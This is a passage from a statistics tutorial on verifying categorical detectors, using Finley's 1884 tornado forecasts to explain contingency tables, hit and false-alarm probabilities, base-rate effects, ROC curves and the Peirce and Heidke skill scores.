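# Scoring a categorical detector: hit probability, false-alarm probability and the Heidke skill score, overall and by subgroup

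## Counting hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections against a reference

A categorical detector is a procedure that assigns each case to one of a few classes. Examples include a weather office that either warns of a tornado or stays silent, and a medical test that comes back positive or negative. To score a detector, an analyst compares its answers case by case with a reference, the record of what happened, and counts how often each answer coincided with each outcome. Meteorologists call this forecast verification. They developed many of the usual scores, although the same formulas appear in medicine, psychology and machine learning under other names.

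The probability of a hit is the share of events that the detector reported. The probability of a false alarm is the share of non-events that it reported as events. The Heidke skill score measures how far the detector's correct answers exceed what chance would produce. All three scores come from the same table of counts, so their reliability depends on the counting. Two careful people can count the same forecasts differently, as two American meteorologists did in the 1880s with a single month of tornado forecasts.

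### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes the programme. Finley worked from surface weather maps drawn at 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. and declared conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. A forecast generally held for eight hours, though in May some of the morning forecasts ran for sixteen. Finley published the results for March, April and May that July, as percentages of correct forecasts. Murphy adds the months together and sets the counts out as a contingency table, which crosses the detector's answers with the reference:

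| | Reference: tornado | Reference: no tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | a = 28 (hits) | b = 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | c = 23 (misses) | d = 2680 (correct rejections) | 2703 |
| Total | 51 | 2752 | n = 2803 |

Each case is one district during one forecast period and falls into exactly one of the four cells. The column totals depend on the weather and who recorded it, while the row totals depend on Finley's forecasts. Some authors swap the letters b and c, so it helps to check the table layout in another source before copying its formula.

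Three quantities describe the margins of the table. The base rate, s, is the share of cases in which the reference records the event, (a + c)/n, which for Finley is 51/2803, or 1.8%. The alarm rate, q, is the share of cases in which the detector reports the event, (a + b)/n, here 100/2803, or 3.6%. Dividing alarms by events gives the frequency bias, (a + b)/(a + c). Finley's is 100/51 = 1.96, so he predicted tornadoes about twice as often as the reference recorded them. A frequency bias of 1 means that the detector reports the event as often as the reference does, but the alarms may still be wrong. Finley would have had a bias of 1 with 51 alarms even if all of them were false.

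A bias well above 1 is common for dangerous events and need not be a mistake. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote Murphy's explanation that people widely regard a missed disaster as more serious than an unfulfilled warning, so forecasters tend to warn too often. Ebert and Milne also give 5% as the base rate below which researchers call events rare, and the base rate for Finley's tornadoes is well below that.

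### Why the share of correct answers misleads

Finley measured his forecasts by the share of correct answers, (a + d)/n. On the pooled counts this is 2708/2803, or 96.6%. Objections followed within weeks. Ebert and Milne cite a letter in *Science* of 15 August 1884, signed "G.", whose writer remarked that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and still average 95%. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the argument at length in the journal that had published Finley's paper; Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, transcribes the opening of his reply. Gilbert found the forecasts encouraging but the scoring fallacious, because Finley had classed predictions of occurrence and of non-occurrence together "as of equal difficulty". Anyone could match the result by predicting "no tornado" for every district and every period. On the pooled counts,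 those predictions would be right in all 2752 tornado-free cases and wrong in the 51 tornado cases, for a score of 98.2%.

The constant answer "no" is right b + d times and the real detector is right a + d times, so the constant answer is right more often whenever b is larger than a, that is, whenever false alarms outnumber hits. Finley had 72 false alarms and 28 hits, so he was right 44 fewer times than the constant answer would have been. With rare events, false alarms usually outnumber hits because there are so many more non-events that could produce a false alarm than events that could produce a hit. Finley's 28 hits were still a real achievement, since 100 alarms scattered at random over the 2803 cases would have caught about two tornadoes.

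The objection is much weaker when the event is common. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a specialist group connected with the World Meteorological Organization, gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct rejections. The share correct is 83%, while a forecaster who said "dry" every day would reach only 71%. Even there, the 83% means little without the 71% for comparison. The US National Weather Service's internal instruction *Verification* (2022) makes the same point with wind. Where gusts stay below 20 knots 80% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts such gusts will be right 80% of the time without showing any skill.

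### Decisions that come before the count

Using a better score than the share of correct classifications does not help if the four counts are arbitrary. The counts depend on several decisions, each of which moves cases between cells of the table differently.

The counts depend on how the event is defined. Murphy reports that Finley took a tornado forecast as verified if one or more funnel-shaped clouds appeared. That was already an interpretation, because the forecasts were only for favorable conditions. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, an 1887 paper on Finley's later forecasts, added that tornadoes are extremely hard to tell from other destructive storms, since one may merge into the other. If the analyst also accepts destructive windstorms, some cases move from the right-hand column to the left, so that false alarms become hits and correct rejections become misses. The row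 totals don't change. In Finley's table the cases without an alarm outnumber those with one by 27 to 1, so a looser definition could easily add more misses than hits. When the event is a measured quantity above some limit, such as wind over 50 knots, raising the limit moves cases the other way.

Many detectors produce a graded output, such as a probability or an index, and an analyst must choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold moves cases between the rows of the table, turning some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, while the numbers of events and non-events stay fixed. Ebert and Milne discuss an avalanche method that compares the present day with similar past days and raises the alarm if at least k of them had avalanches. As k rises, some hits become misses and some false alarms become correct rejections. A single table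 therefore describes a detector at only one threshold. An analyst who picks the threshold that scores best on the test cases will overstate how well the detector does on new ones.

The analyst next decides how close an alarm must come to an event to count as a match. Finley required the path of the funnel cloud to lie clearly within the district during the forecast's valid period. Hazen objected that under this rule a tornado five miles over the boundary counts twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm in the district with the warning and once as a miss in the district next door. If the analyst accepts the alarm as a match, the false alarm becomes a hit and the miss becomes a correct rejection, so all four cells change.

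Hazen tested this on Finley's forecasts for June 1885. Under the strict rule there were 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. Gilbert had proposed dividing hits by the sum of all three, which gives 15%. Hazen then gave a tornado full weight in the inner part of the district, less weight near its edge and in the neighbouring district, and none beyond, and got 49%. Distance does not explain the whole rise, because Hazen also gave some credit for hurricanes and destructive storms that were not tornadoes. But another critic, Curtis, whose work Murphy summarises, applied Gilbert's ratio to the same month's forecasts and found 21% under the strict rule and 40% after letting adjacent districts count. Hazen's 15% and Curtis's 21% are the same ratio for the same month, so the two must have counted differently even under the strict rule.

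Matching rules can also be too tolerant, since an alarm that covers enough ground will match something. Stumpf and Smith, in *New Warning Verification Techniques for FACETs*, describe how the National Weather Service scores its tornado warnings, which forecasters draw as polygons on a map. A warning with at least one tornado report inside it is a hit, however large the polygon. A report inside any warning is also a hit, and a report outside all of them is a miss. Hits are therefore counted in two ways, by warning and by report, and Glahn (2005) notes that the service's detection and false-alarm figures come from two different contingency tables. Anyone combining such figures in one score should first check that the number of hits, a, is the same in both tables.

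### The unit, and why correct rejections depend on it

The unit is what counts as one case, such as a patient, a district over eight hours, or a pixel over one minute. In tornado forecasting, the number of tornadoes limits the number of hits and misses. Correct rejections, the cases in which no event was predicted and none occurred, have no natural limit, because an analyst can add more by dividing time and space more finely or by extending the study to quieter places and seasons.

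Finley's counts show the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst cuts every district into quarters and scores each quarter separately, and that each recorded tornado occasion touches only one quarter while each of Finley's alarms still covers all four. The 28 hits and 23 misses remain. There are now 372 false alarms, four from each unsuccessful alarm and three from each successful one, and correct rejections rise by more than 8,000. If the districts stay whole and the analyst instead adds 10,000 winter cases with neither tornadoes nor alarms, only d changes.

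| | a | b | c | d | Base rate | Frequency bias | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Finley counted | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2680 | 1.8% | 1.96 | 96.6% |
| Districts in quarters | 28 | 372 | 23 | 10,789 | 0.5% | 7.84 | 96.5% |
| 10,000 quiet cases added | 28 | 72 | 23 | 12,680 | 0.4% | 1.96 | 99.3% |

Finley's knowledge of tornadoes is the same in every row. Dividing the districts into quarters quadruples the frequency bias, because each alarm covers an area much larger than the new unit. Ebert and Milne call the general difficulty the scope problem: a forecast for a larger area is less informative, but in a smaller area the event is rarer and one should expect more false alarms. In a large enough region, the event may not be rare. Adding the winter cases raises the share correct to 99.3%, although none of the added forecasts is difficult.

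Finley's table had a definite d because he issued a forecast for every district on a schedule. Modern tornado warnings can be issued at any moment, and Glahn points out that the number of times nobody warned and no tornado came is therefore unknown. Researchers have estimated d in several ways. Glahn mentions one who assumed a forecast every ten minutes whenever radar showed storm tops above 40,000 feet, and others who laid a grid over the area and treated each hour separately. Brooks set aside the trivially easy situations and assumed that a tornado occurs in one of every ten difficult ones, which means nine non-events for every event. Applied to Finley's table, Brooks's assumption would reduce the correct rejections from 2680 to 387 and raise the probability of a false alarm from 2.6% to 15.7%. Glahn objected that Brooks gave no objective rule for separating difficult cases from easy ones.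 If the dividing line shifted over the years, that shift alone might produce a trend in the scores.

Stumpf and Smith avoid the guess by treating each square kilometre in each minute as a separate case. They widen every tornado report to a disc, for example of 5 km, to allow for imprecise reports and for the distance at which people would still want a warning. A grid point inside both a warning and a disc is a hit. A point inside only a warning is a false alarm, a point inside only a disc is a miss, and a point inside neither is a correct rejection. Unlike the polygon rule, this method penalises oversized warnings. The false alarm ratio (the share of alarms that were wrong) is very high, since a tornado touches only a small part of the area under warning. The number of correct rejections, d, also becomes enormous. A companion account from NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency,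 suggests counting a quiet grid point as a correct rejection only if the radar echo there exceeds 30 dBZ, roughly the strength of moderate rain, and leaving the other quiet points out of the table. The detector then gets credit for rejecting storms without tornadoes but not for rejecting clear sky.

Some analysts prefer scores that omit d. Ebert and Milne quote the statistician Ian Jolliffe, who recommends one such score when d is unknown, hard to define or so large that it dominates the other counts. They reply that d is usually known for rare events, which seems true of forecasts issued on a fixed timetable but not of warnings. Omitting d has a considerable drawback, because without it an analyst cannot calculate how many hits chance would have produced. It is usually better to choose a unit at which a user of the detector would make a decision, include only cases in which the event could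 plausibly have occurred, and publish both choices with the counts.

Last, the analyst should decide which subgroups to report, such as months, regions or types of patient. The four counts of the subgroups add up to those of the pooled table. The analyst should define the groups by something other than the detector's answer. A group containing only cases in which the detector raised an alarm has no misses or correct rejections, so its hit probability is 100% by construction. The working group advises making subgroups as homogeneous as possible while keeping enough cases in each. Hazen had already objected to combining districts that see one tornado a year with districts that see thirty.

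### Errors in the reference

The reference can itself be incomplete, although the counts so far treat it as the truth. According to Murphy, Finley conceded at the end of his paper that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and that the reports were incomplete at the time of writing. More recent tornado records have the same problem. *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (2022) applies a statistical model to tornadoes in the central United States from 1975 to 2018, starting from the premise that many go unreported because nobody is there to see them.

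An unreported tornado turns a hit into a false alarm if there was an alarm, and a miss into a correct rejection if there was none. Suppose Finley's stations reported exactly half of the tornado cases that had an alarm and half of those that didn't. The true table would then hold 56 hits, 44 false alarms, 46 misses and 2657 correct rejections. The probability of a hit would still be 55%, as in the published table, but 56 of the 100 alarms would have been correct instead of 28.

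That calculation assumes that the chance of a report does not depend on the forecast, but for modern warnings it probably does. Glahn observes that weather offices are persistent in trying to verify their warnings, and that people search harder for a tornado where they expected one. If observers find every tornado in the same hypothetical true table where there was an alarm, but only half of the others, they record 56 hits and 23 misses. The difference in searching alone raises the hit probability from 55% to 71%. Glahn thought such effects contributed to the improvement in US tornado warnings between 1986 and 2003 but were not the main cause.

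A reference can also record events that never took place, and when events are rare this error does more damage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are true events, and the reference marks 90% of the events correctly and 1% of the non-events wrongly, which is good by most standards. A perfect detector raises 200 alarms, all of them correct. The reference marks 180 of these cases as events, so they count as hits, and the other 20 count as false alarms. It also marks 98 of the 9800 non-events as events, and these count as misses because the detector raised no alarm. The remaining 9702 cases are correct rejections. The hit probability is then 180/278 = 0.65 and the Heidke skill score is 0.75, although a perfect detector should score 1 on both. The frequency bias is 200/278 = 0.72, so the detector also appears to raise too few alarms.

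Nearly all the drop in the probability of a hit comes from the 1% of non-events that the reference wrongly marks as events. If the reference missed the 20 events but marked no false ones, the probability of a hit would be 1 and the Heidke score 0.95. If it found every event but kept the 98 false marks, the probability of a hit would be 0.67 and the Heidke score 0.80. Non-events far outnumber the 200 events, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many false marks, just as a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce more false alarms than hits.

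If the error rates of the reference are known, the calculation can run backwards. Let the reference find a share r of true events and wrongly mark a share w of non-events. Take m cases in which the detector gave the same answer, and let x be the unknown number of true events among them. The reference will on average mark y = rx + w(m − x) of these cases as events, and therefore

x = (y − wm) / (r − w).

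Among the 200 alarms in the example, the reference marked 180 events, so x = (180 − 2)/0.89 = 200. Among the 9800 cases without an alarm, it marked 98, so x = (98 − 98)/0.89 = 0. The correction therefore recovers the perfect table. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert (2005), in *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, build error rates of this kind into a skill score. According to an abstract on the site of CAWCR's *International Verification Methods Workshop*, the rates come from "gold" standard data or expert opinion, and the corrected score has a test of statistical significance. The abstract lists tornado spotting and pilots' reports of icing as cases that need the method.

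The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates, above all w. If an analyst in the example assumed that the reference wrongly marks 0.5% of non-events, when the true figure is 1%, the corrected counts would include about 55 missed events that never happened. The corrected hit probability would be 0.79, better than the raw 0.65 but still far from 1. When counts are small, the formula can return a negative number of events.

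A related method corrects the counts for measured quantities such as wind speed. Bowler (2007), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, takes all the cases in which the forecast was "yes" and examines the distribution of the observed values. Measurement error blurs this distribution, so Bowler uses the known size of the error to remove the blur by deconvolution. The share of the sharpened distribution above the event threshold then gives the corrected counts. In the worked example, the event was wind above 10 m/s at a height of roughly 1.5 km, and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s. The method requires that the errors have a known distribution and be independent of the observed value, the forecast and each other. Bowler notes that the errors are difficult to estimate.

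Independence from the forecast is the easiest requirement for a reference to fail. A reference fails it when observers search harder while a warning is in effect, or when the reference partly comes from the forecasting system. Meteorologists often score forecasts against an analysis, a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with an earlier run of the forecast model. Bowler estimated the correlation between analysis errors and forecast errors at 0.83 for forecasts 12 hours ahead and 0.33 at 72 hours. Scoring a forecast this way gives it credit for errors it shares with the analysis.

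Correcting for errors in the reference matters most when comparing detectors or tracking one over time. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that scoring probability forecasts against faulty observations favours forecasts that predict those observations well, even if they predict the truth less well, so the worse forecaster can score better. A change in the quality of the observations can also hide a real change in forecast performance. The paper proposes a class of scores whose expected value equals the score the forecasts would have received against the truth, with examples that include tornadoes and aircraft icing.

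## The probability of a hit and the probability of a false alarm

In terms of the four counts, the probability of a hit, H, is a/(a + c), and the probability of a false alarm, F, is b/(b + d). Each comes from a single column of the contingency table, so both are conditional on what happened. H is the chance of an alarm when the event occurs, and F is the chance of an alarm when it does not. Finley's counts give

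H = 28/51 = 0.549

F = 72/2752 = 0.026

He warned of slightly more than half of the recorded tornado cases and raised a false alarm in less than 3% of the cases without a tornado. His hit probability, H, is much less certain than his false-alarm probability, F, because H comes from only 51 cases.

H and F need to be read together. A detector that always sounds has an H and an F of 1, and one that never sounds scores 0 on both. If a detector sounds at random in a share q of the cases, its alarms cover about the same share of events as of non-events, so H and F are both close to q. Skill therefore appears as a difference between H and F. Finley raised the alarm in 3.6% of cases, and random alarms at that rate would have given him an H and an F of about 0.036. His H was fifteen times as large, while his F was only a little smaller. A detector can achieve a low F just by seldom sounding. Stephenson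 (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, illustrates this with the boy who cried wolf. Wolves are rare, so most children seldom cry wolf and have a low F.

Kubo, Den and Ishii (2017), in *Verification of operational solar flare forecast*, class H and F as measures of discrimination, meaning how well a detector separates events from non-events. The two numbers contain no information about how common the event is. Once the base rate s and the number of cases n are known as well, an analyst can rebuild the whole table:

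a = nsH, b = n(1 − s)F, c = ns(1 − H), d = n(1 − s)(1 − F)

### The false alarm ratio and the confusion of names

Someone who has just received a warning usually wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. That probability is the false alarm ratio, b/(a + b), not F. The ratio is calculated from a row of the table, and F from a column. For Finley, the false alarm ratio is the 72 false alarms divided by the 100 alarms, or 0.72, whereas F is the same 72 divided by the 2752 tornado-free cases. If there are any false alarms, the two are equal only when a detector has as many hits as correct rejections, which is very unlikely with a rare event.

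Many meteorologists call F the "false alarm rate", which has the same abbreviation, FAR, as the "false alarm ratio". Barnes and colleagues wrote "rate" where they meant "ratio" in one of their papers, and also swapped the headings "forecast" and "observed event" on its contingency table. They corrected both errors in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). Swapping the headings on Finley's table would make the formula for H return 28/100 instead of 28/51. Barnes and colleagues then checked articles published in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007. Of the 26 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

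The confusion persisted after the correction. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a US training page, describes the probability of detection as how often forecasts were correct "given that the forecast predicts an occurrence". Taken literally, that is a/(a + b), which is 0.28 for Finley, rather than H. Win (2021), in *History for FAR and POFD*, reproduces a message to a software help desk from a user affiliated with NOAA, whose group was adding the false alarm ratio and F to its analysis and believed that they "should be similar". They usually diverge for extreme events. As the event becomes rarer, F tends towards zero because nearly every case is a non-event, while the false alarm ratio tends to rise.

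The names in the table below are the common ones in each field.

| | Meteorology | Medicine | Engineering | Machine learning | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/(a + c) | probability of detection, hit rate | sensitivity | probability of detection | recall, true positive rate | 0.549 |
| b/(b + d) | probability of false detection, false alarm rate | 1 − specificity | probability of false alarm | false positive rate | 0.026 |
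| b/(a + b) | false alarm ratio | 1 − positive predictive value | 1 − positive predictive value | 1 − precision | 0.72 |

Even these names can cause confusion. Barnes and colleagues suggested "probability of false detection" for F, which is unambiguous, but they also suggested "probability of false alarm" for the false alarm ratio, and engineers use that phrase for F. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (2018), a paper on medical tests, uses "false alarm rate" to mean the false alarm ratio. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA, 2023) warns that some people divide the false alarms by the total number of cases, which for Finley gives 0.0257, almost the same as F. In mine detection, the false alarm rate is usually a count per unit of area or time, as Simonson explains in *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems*. This rate has units and can exceed 1, and it is useful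 when the correct rejections can't be counted, because F can't be calculated without them.

The best protection is to print the formula and the four counts. Kubo and colleagues report that the World Meteorological Organization's 2014 guidance on tropical cyclone forecasts requires the counts and ranks the scores below them.

### How the base rate links F to the false alarm ratio

The expressions for a and b given earlier lead directly to the false alarm ratio. Dividing b by a + b and cancelling n gives

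false alarm ratio = (1 − s)F / [sH + (1 − s)F]

For Finley the top is 0.982 × 0.0262 = 0.0257. The bottom is the alarm rate, 0.0357, and the result is 0.72 as before.

The same relation is easier to follow in odds. Before Finley made a forecast, the odds of a tornado in a district were 51 to 2752, or about 1 to 54. An alarm multiplies those odds by H/F, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio. Finley's ratio was 21, so after an alarm the odds were about 21 to 54, the same as 28 hits to 72 false alarms. His alarms were quite informative but still wrong most of the time, because tornadoes were so rare.

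The people who build a detector and the people who use it can read the same table correctly and still come to opposite opinions of the detector. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical air cargo scanner that screens 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It finds 90 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer sees an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.05, which look good. The operator has to open 590 items and finds explosives in 90 of them, so 85% of the alarms are false.

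The operator's view matters because people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Cazares cites newspaper reports of two incidents in 1987. On a US warship off Bahrain, somebody had switched off an audible alarm because its beeping was a nuisance, and the radar operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an approaching Iraqi jet. The attack killed 37 sailors. After a train collision near Baltimore killed 15 people, investigators found tape wrapped around the warning whistle in the locomotive cab.

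A test that contains too many events can hide the problem. Cazares suggests testing with equal numbers of threats and harmless items, which is cheap and estimates H and F well, and then calculating the operator's figures from a realistic base rate. The second step is essential because, with the scanner's H and F, the share of alarms that are false is only 5% when half the items are threats, but a third at a base rate of 10%, 85% at 1% and 98% at 0.1%. *Between a ROC and a Hard Place* recommends plotting this relation for medical tests, and gives the example of an assay with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 92%. By the formula, 43% of its positive results would be false in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, and 89% where one in a hundred has it. Two groups with identical H and F can therefore have very different false alarm ratios if their base rates differ.

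If the base rate is the main cause of the false alarms, raising it helps. Cazares adds a more expensive second scanner that examines only the 590 items flagged by the first. It detects 88 of the 90 remaining threats and raises 20 false alarms on the 500 harmless items. Together, the two scanners have an H of 0.88 and an F of 0.002, and only 19% of the final alarms are false. The second scanner's F is 0.04, hardly better than the first one's 0.05. If it had the same H and F on all 10,100 items, it would find 98 threats and raise 400 false alarms, so 80% of its alarms would be false. It does better as the second scanner mostly because threats make up 15% of the items that reach it, compared with 1% of all items. The drawback is that nobody re-examines the 10 threats that the first scanner missed.

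### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold adds both hits and false alarms, so an analyst can usually raise H by accepting a higher F.

Finley left no graded index from which to calculate the exchange, but an invented one shows its likely shape. Suppose that he had given each case a tornado index, that the index followed one bell curve among tornado cases and another of equal width among the rest, and that he warned whenever it passed a fixed level. His H and F would then put the centres of the two curves 2.06 standard deviations apart, and other thresholds would have produced roughly these results:

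| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | H | F | False alarm ratio | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 17 | 17 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Finley's | 28 | 72 | 0.55 | 0.026 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Looser | 36 | 184 | 0.71 | 0.067 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Looser still | 43 | 416 | 0.85 | 0.151 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The index is equally informative in every row. The loosest threshold catches 15 more tornadoes than Finley did but produces 344 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people do with the warnings. The Australian research centre CAWCR gives fog at airports as a case where accepting more false alarms to catch more events may be worthwhile.

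A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F as the threshold changes. It runs from the lower left, where the detector never sounds, to the upper right, where it always does. Random alarms lie on the diagonal between those corners, and a skilled detector's curve bends above it towards the upper left. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, whereas a higher curve means better discrimination. The method came from psychology and engineering, and Glahn (2004) credits Ian Mason with introducing it to meteorology in the early 1980s.

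Human judges can produce a ROC curve too. Swets (1986) explains in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* that one could ask a person to be stricter or more lenient in successive rounds, but that asking for a confidence rating is more efficient. In one study Swets describes, six radiologists read CT scans and six others read radionuclide scans of the same 136 patients, of whom 84 had abnormal brains. They rated the probability of an abnormality on a five-step scale. Counting only the top step as an alarm gives the strictest point on the curve, counting the top two gives the next, and so on. This gives four useful points, because counting all five steps would make every rating an alarm.

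Analysts often reduce the curve to the area beneath it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen event receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The area does not depend on any one threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use. In the invented tornado example, thresholds with F above 0.15 produce more than 400 false alarms in three months, and they take up 85% of the graph's width.

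Detectors with different thresholds cannot be ranked by H alone. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a teaching page, compares two people trying to recognise items they have seen before. Participant A has an H of 0.70 and an F of 0.05, while participant B has an H of 0.75 and an F of 0.24. B's higher H may reflect a greater willingness to answer "old" rather than a better memory.

Suppose A changed a random fifth of A's "new" answers to "old". A's F would rise to 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24, the same as B's, and A's H would rise to 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.76, which is higher than B's. A can therefore beat B at B's own false-alarm level just by changing answers at random. On the graph, B's point lies below the straight line from A's point to the upper right corner. A detector can also cancel some of its alarms at random, which moves its point in a straight line towards the lower left corner. If B's point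 lay above both lines, one point from each detector would not be enough to rank them. The analyst would need more of each curve, or a judgement about how many false alarms a hit is worth.

### The Peirce skill score

The simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to subtract one from the other. The Peirce skill score is

PSS = H − F = (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(b + d)]

and for Finley it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce proposed it in 1884 after reading Gilbert's criticism of Finley, and called it a "measure of the science of the method". Later researchers rediscovered it several times, which is why it also appears as the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant and the true skill statistic.

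The PSS is 1 for a perfect detector and −1 for one that is wrong every time. It equals the vertical distance between the detector's point on the ROC graph and the diagonal. Constant answers score 0, and random alarms score 0 on average, so the score is equitable. A forecaster also can't improve a positive score by randomly withdrawing warnings. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only on heads. That leaves about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. The frequency bias falls from 1.96 to the ideal value of 1, but the PSS halves to 0.261. The false alarm ratio barely changes because the coin removes correct and false warnings at about the same rate.

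Subtracting F from H works better than dividing H by F because the difference does not depend on which class the analyst calls the event. If "no tornado" is the event, H becomes 1 − F and F becomes 1 − H. The difference stays at 0.523, but the ratio drops from 21 to 2.2.

When events are rare, the PSS is heavily weighted towards hits. One more hit would have raised Finley's PSS by 1/51, and he would have had to eliminate 54 false alarms to gain as much. Doubling his false alarms from 72 to 144 would have lowered his PSS only from 0.523 to 0.497, although the share of his warnings that were wrong would have risen from 72% to 84%. This weighting is also why H − F keeps rising down the table of invented thresholds. Stephenson considers it a weakness that the score nearly disregards false alarms, and this is the main consideration in choosing between the PSS and the Heidke score for rare events.

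### When H and F depend on the base rate

Textbooks commonly treat H and F as fixed properties of a detector. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, advises readers to consider sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" for practical purposes. The arithmetic partly supports this, because each probability uses only one column of the table. Doubling the number of events, with no other change, doubles a and c and leaves H unchanged.

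The condition is that no other change takes place. The new events must be as easy to detect as the old ones, the new non-events must be as easy to reject, and the detector must apply the same threshold. If the events are of several kinds, H is an average over them,

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of events that are of the first kind and H₁ is the detector's hit probability for that kind. Suppose a detector catches 90% of strong tornadoes and 40% of weak ones. In a year with equal numbers of each, H is 0.65. In a year when four out of five are weak, H is 0.50, and the detector has not deteriorated. F is an average over kinds of non-event in the same way. Adding 10,000 quiet winter cases to Finley's table leaves H at 0.549 but cuts F from 0.026 to 0.006, because the added non-events are all easy.

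In medicine this is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace it to borderline patients. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a measured quantity passes a limit, as with blood glucose in diabetes. Every measurement has some error, and even a small error can put a person near the limit on the wrong side. They simulated a population whose true glucose followed a bell curve and shifted the curve to change the number of people with diabetes. As the disease became rarer, a larger share of the remaining patients lay just above the limit, so H fell. A smaller share of healthy people lay just below it, so F fell too. With 20% of people affected, H was 0.85 and F was 0.05. In a second simulation, also with 20% affected, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and H was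 0.98 and F was 0.01. Since the base rate was the same, the difference came from the number of borderline cases.

How researchers recruit their subjects can also change H and F. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that is first studied in 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic. Few of these people are borderline cases, and the test's sensitivity (H) and specificity (1 − F) are both 97%. In a second study, of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% rate of infection would calculate from the first study that 22% of positive results are false, and from the second that 50% are. The base-rate formula cannot correct this discrepancy because it adjusts for the number of events and takes H and F as given.

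Sensitivity and specificity also vary with prevalence in real studies, though not always in the same direction. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, and sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. In a larger sample, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, which matches the first simulation. These comparisons between studies cannot show that prevalence itself changes how a test performs. Leeflang and colleagues think that differences in the mix of patients probably affect prevalence, sensitivity and specificity.

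A shift in the effective threshold can look much the same as a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compares scores for machine-learning models on data sets with different base rates. H and 1 − F both correlated strongly with the base rate, while the area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.70 and 0.79. This is probably because a model trained where events are rare assigns low probabilities to nearly everything, so fewer cases pass any given cut-off, and H and F fall together along much the same ROC curve. Human forecasters may do something similar if they warn more readily in tornado season than in winter. Comparing whole ROC curves helps to separate the two explanations, because a change of threshold moves the detector along its curve, whereas a change in the mix of cases usually moves the curve itself.

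## How the Heidke skill score corrects for agreement by chance

The Heidke skill score (HSS) corrects the share of correct forecasts for agreement by chance. That share was 96.6% for Finley's tornado forecasts, but many of them would have been correct wherever he had placed his alarms, because tornadoes were rare. The HSS subtracts the share expected to be correct by chance, then divides the remainder by what a perfect forecaster would have left after the same subtraction.

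It has the same form as most skill scores, which EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for forecasters, writes in words:

skill = (score of the forecast − score of the baseline) / (perfect score − score of the baseline)

In the HSS the score is the share of correct answers and the baseline is chance.

### Deriving the score

If Finley's 100 alarms were scattered at random over his 2803 cases, there would still be 100 alarms and 51 tornadoes, and only the pairing between them would change. *GPROF-IR* (Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues, 2026) uses the HSS to grade rain estimates made from satellite images and describes this baseline as "a random reshuffling of the predictions".

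A tornado occurs in 51 of the 2803 cases, so on average 100 × 51/2803 = 1.82 of the scattered alarms would coincide with a tornado. The totals are fixed, so the other three counts follow by subtraction.

| | Finley | Scattered alarms, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 1.8 | +26.2 |
| False alarms | 72 | 98.2 | −26.2 |
| Misses | 23 | 49.2 | −26.2 |
| Correct rejections | 2680 | 2653.8 | +26.2 |

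Scattered alarms would therefore give 2655.6 correct answers, or 94.74%. Finley had 2708, or 96.61%. He gained 1.87 percentage points over chance, and a perfect forecaster would have gained 5.26, so

HSS = (0.9661 − 0.9474) / (1 − 0.9474) = 0.355

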